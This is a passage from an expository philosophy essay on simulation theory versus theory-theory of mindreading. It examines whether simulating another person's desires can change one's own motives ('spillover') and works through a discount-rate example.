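# Simulation theory of mindreading and whether modelling another's motives changes one's own

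## Two accounts of how people predict one another

Mindreading, in philosophy and cognitive science, means working out what another agent believes, wants, feels or will do. A chess player does it when she tries to predict her opponent's next move, and so does anyone who sees a flatmate leave the house and concludes that he wants a banana and believes the shop still has some. Since the 1980s, simulation theory and theory-theory have been the two dominant accounts of how people do this.

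A chess player might predict her opponent's next move by imagining that she has the black pieces, the plan he seems to have and his view of the weak points in her position. She asks herself what she would play and expects him to play it. Barlassina and Gordon use a case like this in their 2017 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) to introduce simulation theory, the view that mindreading works mainly by reusing one's own mental machinery to re-create the other person's states. The player already has a mechanism that turns beliefs and goals into decisions, since she uses it to choose her own moves. She feeds it his beliefs and goals in place of hers and attributes the resulting decision to him. She needs no general information about how chess players think.

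Or she might reason about him as she would about anything else that behaves in a regular way. He wants her bishop and believes that pushing a pawn will trap it. People generally decide to do what they believe will get them what they want, so he will push the pawn. Theory-theory is the view that mindreading works mainly by applying a body of knowledge, usually tacit, about how minds work. The premise about what people generally decide is a typical piece of that knowledge. "Tacit" means that the player may be unable to state the premise. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, compares the case with grammar, where speakers judge at once whether a sentence is well formed even though most of them could not write down the rules.

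Both routes lead her to predict the same pawn move, so the prediction does not show which one she took. On the first, something like his desire for the bishop enters the process she uses to make her own decisions, whereas on the second she only has a belief about his desire, as she might have a belief about his rating.

### The aeroplane and the wind tunnel

Stich and Nichols (1992) gave simulation theory its best-known illustration in *Folk Psychology*, a paper attacking the theory. An aeronautical engineer wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed. She can calculate this from the plane's specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics, or she can build a model and watch it in a wind tunnel. The second method also needs a little theory, because she has to decide which properties of the plane her model must share, but her prediction comes mostly from observing the model.

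An engineer with a good memory could do the calculation in her head, but she could not run the wind tunnel test there. An imagined model in imagined air does whatever she expects it to do, so she would have no way to get the right answer unless stored information about planes guided her imagination. Predicting people is different because the predictor has a working human mind of her own, and in simulation she uses that mind as the model.

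Stich and Nichols use a diagram to show how a person could run her own decision-making system to predict someone else without acting on the result. Ordinarily, the system takes in a person's beliefs and desires, reaches a decision, and passes it to the "action controllers", which organise the movements needed to carry it out. To simulate someone else, the predictor disconnects the system from the action controllers and feeds it *pretend inputs*, which are imagined beliefs and desires that she does not have herself but that stand in for the other person's. A decision-making system is running *off-line* when it runs on pretend inputs and its output is used for prediction instead of action.

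In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barlassina and Gordon give the example of Frank, who is standing outside the Central Café, wants a beer and believes he can buy one inside. His decision-making system produces a decision to go in, and he goes in. Someone elsewhere who imagines wanting the beer and being at the door also reaches a decision, but it is an imagined one and she stays where she is.

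The pretence can be quite small. In an example of Gordon's that Davies quotes, a person asks himself what he would do if he heard footsteps in the basement. He pretends only that he hears the sound. His belief that it would probably mean an intruder is real, as is his aversion to intruders, and both help shape the pretend decision. Predicting somebody else takes more pretending, since he must also adjust for how that person differs from him. But even in this early version, off-line decision-making drew on real beliefs and aversions.

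Alvin Goldman, another of the theory's founders, set out in 1989 the conditions under which a simulation should be accurate. The simulator and the target must start in the same or relevantly similar states, and the same or a relevantly similar process must then operate on those states in both people. The simulator doesn't need to know what that process is. Goldman was partly replying to Daniel Dennett, who had objected that someone pretending to be a suspension bridge in a high wind can draw only on what he knows about bridges, and that pretending to have another person's beliefs should be no different. Under Goldman's conditions the two cases differ because a person is nothing like a bridge but much like other people, so he needs a theory to predict the bridge but can simulate another person. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it also means that a simulation's accuracy is limited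 by how alike the two people are.

### Where the two theories came from

The idea that people understand one another by imagining themselves in each other's place is much older than cognitive science. Gordon traces it to David Hume and Adam Smith, who wrote about sympathy in 1739 and 1759. Kant thought that to represent a thinking being, one must put oneself in that being's place. Wilhelm Dilthey and R. G. Collingwood later turned the idea into a method for historians. As the reference entry *Simulation Theory* makes clear, the modern theory concerns only the ordinary, prescientific practice of understanding other people, not how historians ought to work.

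The modern form of simulation theory dates from 1986, when Jane Heal and Gordon published separate papers against the prevailing view. Cognitive scientists then explained most abilities, such as parsing sentences and recognising objects, by positing an internal store of rules or principles, and they assumed that mindreading worked the same way. Heal calls this the functional strategy in her 1986 paper, *Replication and Functionalism* (reprinted as Heal 2003). On this strategy, people view each other as they view stars or clouds, as complex objects whose hidden insides they can only form hypotheses about. She argued that a "replicative" strategy was much more plausible. Goldman began defending simulation theory in 1989, and his book *Simulating Minds* (2006) remains its fullest statement.

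Simulation theorists have never agreed on the details. Goldman holds that a predictor runs the simulation, looks inward to see what state it has produced, classifies that state and then attributes it to the other person. Gordon thinks the predictor doesn't need to look inward, because she has already become the other person in imagination, much as an actor becomes a character. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) still rests much of the case on economy, since a brain with its own planning system has little reason to build and store a theory of planning systems. He now adds that the inputs to the planning system are by default the same for oneself and for others, and that the brain separates them only when it has some reason to, such as a failed prediction. On this version, the predictor starts with a single stock of facts and attractions and sorts some of it into hers and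 his as needed, rather than copying her own view of the world across to the other person.

Adam Morton named the opposing account "theory-theory" in 1980. In 1978, the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff had asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, their question led child psychologists to ask when children acquire one. "Theory of mind" has since become a common name for mindreading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* warns that this name is unfortunate because it presupposes that mindreading depends on a theory.

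In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1995) define theory-theory broadly, as the view that people predict behaviour by drawing on an internally represented body of information, or misinformation, about minds. This information might contain laws, or it might be more like what a person knows about cooking. Their definition also leaves open how people acquire it, the question that has divided theory-theorists most. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman hold that children acquire the theory as scientists would, by collecting evidence, framing hypotheses and revising them when predictions fail. Nativists, such as Alan Leslie and Peter Carruthers, hold that a significant part of the theory is innate, and that its core matures in a mental module devoted to representing mental states.

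The two versions explain the same childhood mistake differently. In an experiment that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to the cupboard. Asked where Maxi will look, five-year-olds point to the box, but children of about three point to the cupboard, where the chocolate is. Wellman thinks the younger children have a cruder theory, in which beliefs simply copy the world, and that they replace it at about four. Leslie thinks they already have the concept of belief but lack the self-control to suppress the default answer, which is the truth. Leslie (2000) argues more generally that the concept comes before any opinions a child forms about when beliefs go wrong. Simulation theorists say instead that older children have become more flexible in imagination. Davies judged in 1994 that simulation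 theorists and theory-theorists could both give a principled account of these results, and that the empirical debate was rather inconclusive.

### Hybrid accounts

Most researchers now accept some mixture of the two. In *Cognitive Empathy*, Spaulding treats simulating and inferring as two familiar strategies, and asks when people are likely to use each and when each is likely to work. Goldman, an early defender of simulation theory, and Nichols and Stich, early critics of it, have also moved toward a mixed view.

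One kind of hybrid account supplements theory with simulation. Stich and Nichols give the example of Sven, who believes that all Italians like pasta and has just met Maria, an Italian. To predict what Sven will say if asked whether Maria likes pasta, a predictor could consult a theory of how people reason. It may be easier for her to simulate his reasoning by drawing a conclusion from his premises herself and attributing it to him. This tells her only what Sven believes. To predict what he will do, she can then use general knowledge about how beliefs and desires produce behaviour.

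In the other kind, people predict one another mostly by simulation and use theory where simulation falls short. Heal uses simulation for the rational steps from one thought to another and theory for the rest. If a friend wants sushi and believes that he can order it by ringing Yama Sushi, then imagining that want and that belief is enough to predict the call. If the friend has taken a drug, imagination doesn't help, and the predictor has to know what the drug does to people. She could take the drug herself, but that would not count as simulation. Goldman allows a different combination, in which the predictor first simulates what she herself would do and then corrects the answer for the differences she knows of between herself and the other person.

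It matters which hybrid is right, because a hybrid can include plenty of simulation without simulating any desires. When a prediction comes from general knowledge, the other person's desire never passes through the predictor's own decision-making. In the case of Sven, the predictor borrows premises and a pattern of inference but may rely on general knowledge for everything to do with desire, whereas in the sushi case she borrows the desire itself.

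### Spillover and sympathy

Suppose that a person does predict somebody else by running her own decision-making on his desires. Why would none of them stay with her?

Stich and Nichols ran into the same difficulty with beliefs. When a predictor uses her own reasoning to simulate Sven's and concludes that Maria likes pasta, she would end up believing this herself if the conclusion went straight into her beliefs, even if she knows many Italians who dislike pasta. Some mechanism has to turn it into a belief about Sven first. A borrowed desire presumably needs similar handling. If that handling sometimes fails, the result is *spillover*, a change in one's own motives towards those of the agent modelled, caused by the modelling. The requirement that the modelling cause the change excludes a person who orders a beer at the Central Café because she trusts Frank's praise of it. She has changed her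 mind on evidence and need not have simulated anybody.

Spillover is easy to confuse with sympathy, in the modern sense of wanting another person to do well. A woman who sympathises with Frank wants him to have his beer, though she may dislike beer herself, whereas a woman to whom his desire has spilled over wants a beer of her own. If the café has one bottle left, the sympathiser lets Frank have it, while the other woman competes with him for it. Good simulation doesn't require goodwill either, since a swindler has every reason to imagine his victim's hopes accurately. Barlassina and Gordon note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that putting oneself in a chess opponent's place may be called a kind of empathy, but without any implication of sympathy or benevolence. What Hume called sympathy, however, was largely the passing of feelings from one person to another, which is closer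 to spillover than to kindness.

Chess is a convenient example of prediction but a poor place to look for spillover. The opponent's main desire is "I want to win", and if the player adopted it unchanged, she would have the same desire she started with. If she instead began to hope that *he* would win, that would look like sympathy. Spillover is easier to see in motives that two people can each have about their own affairs and to different degrees, such as a taste for risk or impatience for a reward.

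## What is reused when a decision is simulated

A woman who simulates a man's decision could be left with his desires if she runs them through the mechanism that makes her own decisions. It is not obvious how this could happen if she only builds a likeness of his state of mind. Simulation theorists have disagreed about whether resemblance or the use of the same mechanism makes something a simulation.

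### Resemblance and reuse

Most standard examples concern seeing, where the issues are easier to picture. Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana while her brother, in another room, visualises one. His mental image seems to simulate her visual experience, and the simplest explanation is that it resembles the experience. The two have similar content, feel somewhat alike and may depend on similar brain activity. But if his image resembles her experience, her experience also resembles his image. If resemblance were enough for simulation, Lisa would therefore be simulating her brother just by looking at a banana.

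Goldman dealt with this symmetry in 2006 by adding that a simulation must fulfil one of its functions by resembling its target. Mental images plausibly have the function of resembling visual experiences, but visual experiences don't have the function of resembling images. Susan Hurley objected in 2008 that this still fails to separate simulation from theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her point with Rosanna, a super-reasoner who knows enough about vision to produce an image of a banana by reasoning alone. Her image resembles Lisa's visual experience as closely as Lisa's brother's image does, but she produced it in the way theory-theory describes. Hurley concluded that the essential feature of simulation is *reuse*, which means using a mechanism for something other than its primary function. Lisa uses her visual mechanism to see the banana and her brother reuses his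 to visualise one, but Rosanna produces her image without using hers.

Goldman objected that reusing the same type of mechanism is not enough for simulation. If Lisa looks at her banana while her brother visualises the Golden Gate Bridge, he is reusing the type of mechanism she is using, but it would be bizarre to call his image of a bridge a simulation of her experience. Barlassina and Gordon therefore adopt a definition on which one mental state simulates another if it both resembles the other in significant respects and comes from reusing the type of mechanism whose ordinary use produced the other.

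Rosanna's pretend decision to enter the Central Café simulates Frank's real one if the two decisions are alike and she reaches hers with the same kind of mechanism he used. Only the second condition gives any reason to expect that simulating Frank's motives will change Rosanna's, because she could work out his decision in perfect detail without using the part of her mind that makes her own decisions.

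Gallagher, in *Reuse and body-formatted representations in simulation theory*, grants that reuse offers an interesting account of how evolution adapts old mechanisms to new tasks, but objects that it doesn't explain how the mechanisms work. For instance, knowing that one mechanism does two jobs doesn't explain what keeps the results of one job from affecting the other.

The evidence for reuse is much better for vision than for thought. Visualising recruits some of the brain areas involved in seeing, and patients whose brain damage leaves them unaware of the left half of the space in front of them also omit the left half of scenes they imagine. Barlassina and Gordon acknowledge that direct evidence is scarce for imagined belief. They rely mainly on the argument that reusing the existing belief-forming mechanism would have taken fewer resources than evolving another.

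People can make some everyday predictions about others by reusing their own thinking, without any pretence. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) imagine one of them predicting what answer the other will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789. The obvious method is to do the sum. They call this actual-situation simulation, because the predictor puts himself in the other person's situation and notes his own response. What they call pretence-driven off-line simulation needs extra parts, such as a generator of pretend desires. The fact that people predict sums by doing them is no evidence that the mind has these parts.

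Only the pretence-driven kind could cause spillover. In another of their examples, a man takes a psychoactive drug to learn how it will affect a friend, and he may come to want strongly to sleep. He then has the desire he expects his friend to have, but the drug caused it, and he would have it even if he had forgotten about his friend.

### A spare mechanism for other people

Even a person who runs pretend inputs might not run them through the mechanism that makes her own decisions. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, compares the mind to a heart. If someone could disconnect his heart and feed it pretend inputs, he could predict how climbing three flights of stairs would affect another person's pulse. Heal remarks that this sounds risky and that it might be better to carry a spare heart for the experiments. He might likewise carry a spare mind for predicting other people.

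Barlassina and Gordon present the case with two decision-making mechanisms. One takes a person's real beliefs and desires and produces real decisions. The other follows the same logical principles, but takes imagined beliefs and desires and produces imagined decisions. If a woman imagines wanting Frank's beer and uses the second mechanism to reach an imagined decision, she hasn't reused the type of mechanism that made his decision. Anyone who thinks she has still simulated him must give up the condition that simulation requires such reuse. Heal concluded that a definition of simulation should not refer to mechanisms.

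Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft gave two reasons in 2002 for preferring a single mechanism for real and imagined decisions. One mechanism is more economical than two, and imagined decisions don't seem to be isolated from real beliefs and desires, as they would be under what they call "a system of inferential apartheid" between imagination and belief. For example, a man who imagines footsteps in the basement relies on his real belief about intruders and his real aversion to them.

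The second reason is stronger, but it only counts against a duplicate mechanism that has no access to the person's real states. A duplicate that could read her real beliefs and desires without changing them would explain the footsteps case just as well as a single mechanism does. The remaining reason, economy, is a reason to expect a single mechanism but does not prove there is one.

Stich and Nichols distinguished simulation from theory by whether a person predicts others' decisions by taking their only decision-making mechanism offline or by using a duplicate, which they counted as a kind of stored theory. Heal doubted that much in the philosophy of mind could depend on this difference. But it matters a great deal to whether simulating another's motives changes one's own. A duplicate with the same logic would give the same predictions, right and wrong, as the original. However, even if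 simulating other people changed the duplicate, the mechanism that makes the person's own decisions would stay the same. Accurate predictions, or even exactly the mistakes that simulation theory leads one to expect, therefore can't show that simulated motives can affect real ones.

Roush (2016), in *Simulation and Understanding Other Minds*, takes up Heal's remark about the heart and argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to the drawbacks of using one's own mind to simulate another's. Unlike a theorist, a simulator has "skin in the game". A nurse who re-experiences a patient's pain may wince and work less efficiently, or feel an urge to leave the room. Roush also suggests that simulating another person's action could make a similar action more likely in oneself. She compares this with "marking", in which dancers go through a routine in imagination or with token movements.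 Marking trains a dancer to perform the routine correctly without tiring her muscles. The comparison supports the idea that off-line practice can change later behaviour, but it is weaker support for spillover, because a dancer who marks is rehearsing a part she already intends to dance. Roush herself distinguishes this from imagining someone else dance it.

### Goldman's three stages and Gordon's transformation

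The definition of simulation does not mention other people. If Napoleon visualised a red apple in 1815, then on the combined definition he was simulating everyone who has ever seen a red apple or ever will. Simulation theorists must therefore also explain how a simulated state comes to represent someone else's, and Goldman and Gordon explain this very differently.

Goldman's predictor first simulates, then introspects, then attributes. He uses "introspection" for a process that takes the neural properties of the simulated state as input and outputs a category, such as "decision" or "belief". He counts only the attribution, here the judgement that Frank will decide to go in, as mindreading, and treats the simulation as one of its causes.

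In Gordon's account, the predictor becomes the other person in imagination, and this simulation can itself be the mindreading. Once "I" refers to Frank in her imagination, she is already representing his state of mind, without first attributing anything to herself. To say what he believes, she considers, from within the role, what is true. Gordon calls this an *ascent routine*. He takes the idea from Gareth Evans, who observed that a person asked whether she believes Manchester is bigger than Sheffield will answer by thinking about the cities, not her own mind. Peter Carruthers objects that the routine may work for beliefs but is hard to extend to goals, decisions and intentions. This is a serious gap in an account of how people understand each other's motives.

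Gordon's version allows more spillover than Goldman's. Goldman's predictor ends with a judgement about Frank, which she can keep after the pretend desire has gone. Gordon's predictor imagines the desire in the first person, as "I want a beer", and it counts as Frank's only because she is playing Frank. If she did not fully leave the role, she might have no separate record that the desire was his. She would probably also have taken on more of Frank, since becoming him in imagination means adopting his preferences and dispositions as well as his situation.

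Goldman's version also has a weak point, because a predictor who introspects might mistake the pretend desire for one of her own. She would then be wrong about what she wants, but her desires would not have changed. For example, she might tell an interviewer that she wants a beer and then not drink the one she is given. An experiment that relied only on self-reports could easily confuse this error with spillover.

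### Imagined deciding and mirroring

Everything so far has concerned what Goldman calls high-level simulation, which is typically conscious, voluntary and guided by imagination. He contrasts it with low-level simulation, which is typically unconscious and automatic and begins when a person perceives something. The main examples come from research on mirror neurons. In the early 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti's group in Parma recorded from single neurons in the macaque premotor cortex, a region involved in preparing movements. They found that some neurons that fired when a monkey grasped an object also fired when it watched an experimenter grasp one.

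Later studies suggested that people have similar mechanisms for actions and for some feelings. Bruno Wicker and colleagues (2003) scanned participants while they watched videos of disgusted faces and then while they inhaled foul smells. In both conditions, the left anterior insula, an area deep in the side of the brain, responded preferentially to disgust. Simulation theorists take this as reuse, in which the mechanism that protects people from rotten food also responds to other people's disgust.

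Critics deny that mirroring is simulation, or that it is mindreading, or both. In *Simulation trouble*, Gallagher argues that simulation requires pretence and a simulator who uses the process to understand someone, and that the firing of neurons meets neither condition. This is partly a disagreement about words, since the combined definition requires only resemblance and reuse. A more damaging objection is that feeling disgust at the sight of John's face is not the same as judging that John is disgusted. Goldman accepts this and treats mirroring as a cause of the judgement, but he then needs evidence that it is one. The evidence for actions is poor. When Barlassina and Gordon reviewed it in 2017, nobody had tested whether disrupting a monkey's mirror neurons impairs its understanding of actions, and studies of people with brain damage were inconclusive.

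Mirroring may even come after the understanding it is supposed to explain. As Roush describes the experiments, a monkey's mirror neurons do not fire when it sees a grasping movement if it knows there is no apple for the hand to reach. The movement alone doesn't reveal that the apple is missing. Gergely Csibra and Pierre Jacob infer that some other process identifies the goal first and that the mirror neurons respond to its output.

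The evidence on emotions is better. Huntington's disease damages the disgust mechanism, among much else. People with the disease have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, even though their perception and their general knowledge about disgust are intact. But they can still recognise disgust from visual cues other than faces. Barlassina concluded in 2013 that people attribute disgust partly by simulation and partly by theory.

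Mirroring is less likely than imagined deciding to give an observer someone else's motives. Someone who mirrors Frank's hand closing round a glass may reproduce something of the movement and its immediate goal, but not how much he values the beer or how long he would wait for it. Disgust is closer to a motive because it includes an aversion. Barlassina and Gordon mention the hypothesis that disgust mirroring evolved because it helps animals learn from one another what to eat. If that is right, disgust mirroring is working as it should when it passes on an aversion. But the observer could acquire the aversion without working out what anybody felt, in which case mindreading would not have caused it.

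### Whether there are pretend desires

Simulationists hold that imagined deciding takes pretend beliefs and pretend desires as inputs. Pretend beliefs are fairly uncontroversial. Liao and Gendler (2011), in *Pretense and imagination*, report the view that belief and imagination share a "single code", meaning that the same mechanisms process both. For example, a woman who imagines that Frank is at the café door and knows that the café sells beer will conclude, within her imagining, that he could buy one. Perner, in *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, drew a related distinction between simulating the content of a person's thoughts, which in some cases is almost unavoidable, and simulating the person's attitudes to that content, which is contested.

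The disputed attitude here is desire. *Desire-Like Imagination* (Kind, 2016) surveys a literature that uses three names for roughly the same state. Currie and Ravenscroft call it desire-like imagining, Goldman calls it make-desire, and Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan call it i-desire. This state is related to desire as imagining is to belief. It is not a special sort of desire, and it also differs from imagining that one has a desire, which is a belief-like imagining about a desire.

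Kind uses an example from the board game Settlers of Catan to show why simulation theorists posit pretend desires. Stefanie is trying to predict whether her opponent will build on a site that yields wheat and ore or one that yields wood and brick. She wants wood and brick, but his strategic situation is different, so she can't consult her own desires and must simulate his as well as his beliefs. Kind finds this a forceful argument for pretend desires. The example shows that Stefanie needs to take his desires into account, but she could do that by believing that he wants wheat and ore and inferring that he will build where he can get them. She would then need no desire-like state.

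In *Wanting Things You Don't Want*, Doggett and Egan (2007) argue from pretend play and from emotional responses to imagined events. In one of their examples, retold by Kind, a viewer of *The Sopranos* roots for Tony Soprano, a mafia boss, as he runs from the police. She knows that he doesn't exist, and she doesn't want real mafia bosses to escape. Her attitude resembles wanting, but it doesn't seem to be an ordinary desire.

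According to the conference abstract *A (new) argument for i-desires* (2026), an ordinary desire tends to fade once a person believes it is satisfied, as the wish to avoid surgery fades when a patient learns she doesn't need any. But someone rereading a novel about an impending disaster can feel afraid again in the early chapters, even though she knows from the last chapter that no disaster was coming. The abstract concludes that her fear depends on an i-desire, which no fact about the real world could satisfy. An opponent might answer that a reader absorbed in the third chapter isn't thinking about the last one, so an ordinary desire could persist for the time being.

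The main opposing strategy explains the same behaviour with ordinary desires. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich accept that pretence and belief share a code and an inference mechanism, but deny that pretend desires motivate pretend play. On their account, a child who crawls about barking has a real desire to behave somewhat like a dog, and real beliefs about dogs. Viewers of fiction might likewise have real desires about fictional characters, as people do about the dead.

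Spaulding (2015), in *Imagination, Desire, and Rationality*, raises a problem for using pretend desires to explain mindreading. Advocates of pretend desires say that these states motivate pretend behaviour, as when a child pretends to drink tea. But a person who works out that someone else wants tea feels no urge to pretend to drink it. Nothing suggests that she is suppressing the urge, which people would have to do constantly, given how often they read minds. It is also hard to believe that the pretend desires used in mindreading are unusual ones that don't motivate, since mindreading is much more common than pretence. Kind sees the same tension. Simulation theorists use pretend desires to explain why someone who simulates a wish for revenge doesn't seek it, whereas theorists of pretence use them to explain why children act. A simulation theorist could avoid this conflict by giving up the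 explanation of pretence and stipulating that pretend desires never lead to action.

A more basic doubt is whether pretend desires differ from real ones at all. Tooming (2015) argues in *Without pretense* that it is unclear whether pretend desires are a distinct kind of state, and that Goldman's account of high-level mindreading may therefore be incoherent. Tagliafico (2011) similarly argues that, on the conception of desire Carruthers defends, there is no principled distinction between pretend and real desires.

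These answers have different consequences for spillover. If the predictor only believes that Frank wants a beer, she has no desire-like state that could spill over. If she has a pretend desire of a separate kind, with no connection to action, spillover would require that state to turn into an ordinary desire or produce one indirectly. But if she simulates Frank's desire, and Tooming and Tagliafico are right that it doesn't differ in kind from her own, then only its temporary disconnection from action, or some mark that it belongs to Frank, would keep her from having an ordinary desire for beer. Philosophers have used the claim that there is no difference in kind against simulation theory, but if the simulation happens anyway, that claim would make spillover easier to understand.

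### Four things that self and other might share

The claim that a person reuses "her decision-making system" to simulate someone else's decision is vague, because she might reuse any of at least four parts of it. The first is the *procedure*, the steps that lead from beliefs and desires to a decision. The second is the set of *stored values*, which record how much she wants a beer, a coffee or a sum of money next week. The third is the *scale* on which value is represented. Her brain has an *agent-independent value code* if the same pattern of activity stands for "worth a lot" whether the option is worth a lot to her or to the person she is modelling. The fourth is the *learning signal*, the difference between the reward she expected and the reward she got, which her brain uses to revise the stored values.

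Simulating a decision requires only the procedure for making it. Suppose a beer costs four euros and is worth six to Frank but only one to the woman predicting his choice. She applies the rule "buy it if it is worth more than it costs" to his figures and correctly predicts that he will buy the beer. She then applies it to her own figures and decides not to buy one. Using the rule for Frank does not change her own taste for beer.

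Sharing the stored values is riskier. If she has no figure for Frank and uses her own, she will wrongly predict that he walks past the café, which is an egocentric error. If she replaces her one with his six to run the simulation and doesn't fully restore her own value afterwards, she will want beer more than before, which is spillover.

A shared scale doesn't by itself change her own valuation, because six euros' worth of value can mean the same for both of them while her own figure stays at one. But the value alone doesn't identify its owner, so her brain has to keep track of that in some other way. Evidence for an agent-independent value code would therefore show that one obstacle to spillover is missing, but not that spillover occurs.

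A shared learning signal could cause the damage even if she kept the value beer has for him separate from its value for her throughout. Suppose she expects Frank to refuse a second beer and he orders one. The surprise should raise her estimate of what beer is worth to him. If it also raises the value she has stored for herself, her own taste will move towards his, and the change will last after she stops thinking about him.

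## The argument that simulated motives leak into real ones

If a surprise about Frank's taste for beer also revised the predictor's own taste, some of his motives would become hers. Simulation theory alone gives no reason to expect this. To get from the claim that people predict one another by simulation to the claim that simulating a motive changes one's own, one needs six premises:

1. People predict others by reusing their own decision-making machinery.
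2. To do this, they must hold pretend desires apart from real ones.
3. They hold them apart imperfectly.
4. The separation fails from other to self as well as from self to other.
5. The effect outlasts the simulation.
6. The effect reaches people's motives, and not only their moods or their descriptions of themselves.

Premises 1 and 2 are part of simulation theory, but a simulation theorist could deny any of the other four. She might think that people keep pretend desires separate from real ones, or that a predictor's own desires distort her picture of Frank while his never affect her. The argument also needs premises 4, 5 and 6 to be true of the same episodes. Other people's viewpoints might slow one's judgements for a fraction of a second, and months of rehearsal might leave an actor with his character's walk. Neither effect is a lasting change of motive caused by working out what somebody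 wants, so even together they wouldn't show that such a change occurs.

### A worked example

Impatience is a convenient motive to work with because psychologists can put a number on it. They often describe how a person values a delayed reward with the formula

value = amount / (1 + k × days)

where k is the person's discount rate, a number saying how steeply a reward loses value with delay. A higher k means greater impatience.

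Suppose Clara's k is 0.01, and she can have either £15 now or £20 in 30 days. The later sum is worth 20 / 1.3, or £15.38, to her, so she waits. Frank's k is 0.05, so the £20 is worth 20 / 2.5, or £8, to him, and he takes the £15.

Clara has to predict Frank's choice. If her model of him shares only the formula with her own decision-making, she sets k to 0.05, calculates a value of £8 and correctly predicts that he will take the £15. When her own turn comes, she sets k to 0.01, calculates £15.38 as before and waits. She could predict Frank's choices every day for a year without becoming less patient, because predicting them doesn't change her own k.

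Suppose instead that predicting Frank moves her own k a tenth of the way from 0.01 towards his 0.05, measured on a log scale, where equal steps multiply k by equal factors. Her k is then about 0.0117, which makes the £20 worth £14.79 to her, so she takes the £15. She would do the same at any k above 0.0111, so moving a fifteenth of the way would have been enough.

If the immediate offer had been £12, Clara would have waited in either case. A small change in k affects only choices that were already close, and people make close choices inconsistently. One flipped choice would therefore be weak evidence that her k had changed, so an experimenter would have to estimate it from many choices made before and after she modelled Frank.

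Three other outcomes in this example would not count as spillover. If Clara used her own k of 0.01 to predict Frank's choice and concluded that he would wait, she would make an egocentric error. If her k rose to 0.0117 but returned to 0.01 as soon as she stopped thinking about him, premise 5 would be false of her. If she began to describe herself as impatient but still waited for the £20, premise 6 would be false.

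### Quarantine

The main support for premise 1 is still the argument from economy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman adds some evidence from neuroscience. A set of brain regions known as the default network supports remembering one's past, imagining one's future, taking another person's perspective and finding one's way around. Goldman takes this as a sign that a single mechanism, imagination, directs all these activities. This support is modest because the regions that direct a simulation need not be the ones that hold Clara's preferences.

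The best objection to premise 1 is that Clara may predict Frank from general knowledge about impatient people or with a duplicate mechanism, neither of which uses her own k. The premise is also ambiguous. It is true if it means only that her predictions of Frank and her own choices share a formula, but the argument works only if they also share whatever holds k.

Premise 2 concerns what Goldman calls *quarantine*, which means keeping one's own mental states out of the simulation. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman who thinks candidate A is the obvious choice wants to predict how an acquaintance will vote. She recalls things he has said, and perhaps how he dresses and what he eats, and uses these to get into character as him, as an actor would. In that role, she might choose candidate B. Her own preference for A would spoil the prediction if it stayed in the simulation, so she has to inhibit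 it.

Goldman mostly uses "quarantine" to mean keeping one's own states out of the simulation. Tamar Szabó Gendler, a philosopher who works on imagination, uses it to mean keeping imagined states from spreading beyond the imagining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) gives the example of children at a make-believe tea party, who don't expect the table to get wet when someone "spills" the "tea". Someone who imagines winning the lottery likewise doesn't expect to find a million dollars in her account. Premise 2 covers both kinds of quarantine, but spillover from simulated motives into real ones would be a failure of Gendler's kind.

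A simulator needs this second kind of quarantine because the simulated state occurs in her own mind. *Under influence* (De Vignemont and Mercier, 2013) draws attention to Goldman's view that a pretend desire belongs to the person simulating, although she can tag it as somebody else's. Clara's pretend impatience is thus her own state, tagged with Frank's name, and she could lose the tag but keep the impatience. If she only believed that Frank was impatient, his name would be part of what she believed, so she could not lose it without losing the belief.

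An opponent of premise 2 can reply that pretend desires don't need to be kept separate from real ones if, as some defenders of pretend desires think, they have no connection to action. This reply is hard to reconcile with the evidence that real beliefs and aversions enter simulations freely, as with the footsteps in the basement. But that evidence shows only that real states can enter a simulation.

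### Egocentric errors

The main evidence that quarantine is imperfect comes from egocentric errors. The standard example is young children who expect Maxi to look where the chocolate really is, but adults make such errors too. De Vignemont and Mercier describe an experiment that Boaz Keysar and colleagues published in 2003. Participants first hid an object in a bag, so that the experimenter didn't know about it. The experimenter then gave rough descriptions of objects and asked the participants to move them around a grid. When a description fitted the hidden object better than anything on the grid, participants frequently took the object in the bag, even though the experimenter could only have meant something on the grid.

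In a similar error, the *curse of knowledge*, people fail to set aside what they know when they judge what others will think. Colin Camerer and colleagues reported in 1989 that business experts failed to discount their own knowledge when predicting how less informed people would forecast company earnings. On Goldman's account, the experts use their own beliefs in the simulation instead of the forecasters' beliefs. Simulation theory predicts such errors because inhibiting one's own mental states takes effort.

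De Vignemont and Mercier doubt that the errors favour simulation theory as strongly as Goldman supposes. Keysar's participants may have matched a description to the object that fitted it best, without considering the experimenter's mind. When people do consider another's mind, they may be following a sensible rule of thumb, since others often share their beliefs, and a theory-theorist can accept such a rule. The curse of knowledge therefore shows that people's own states affect their judgements about others, but a failure of quarantine is only one possible cause.

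Even if Goldman is right about the cause, egocentric errors support premise 3 only in the direction from self to other. De Vignemont and Mercier divide a simulation into four steps: the predictor selects inputs, runs her own processes on them off-line, obtains an output and attributes it to the other person. Egocentric errors happen at the first step. If Clara uses her own k of 0.01 to predict that Frank will wait, his k of 0.05 never enters the simulation, so it cannot leak out of it.

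Frequent egocentric errors are mild evidence against spillover, because the more of herself Clara leaves in her model of Frank, the less of him she simulates. Someone who always assumed that others were just like her would never simulate a motive she could pick up from them. There is also reason to expect Clara's own motives to leak into the simulation more easily than simulated motives leak into her own. Her patience is a settled state that she relies on every day, whereas the pretend impatience lasts only as long as she makes the effort to imagine it.

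### Interference from another person's viewpoint

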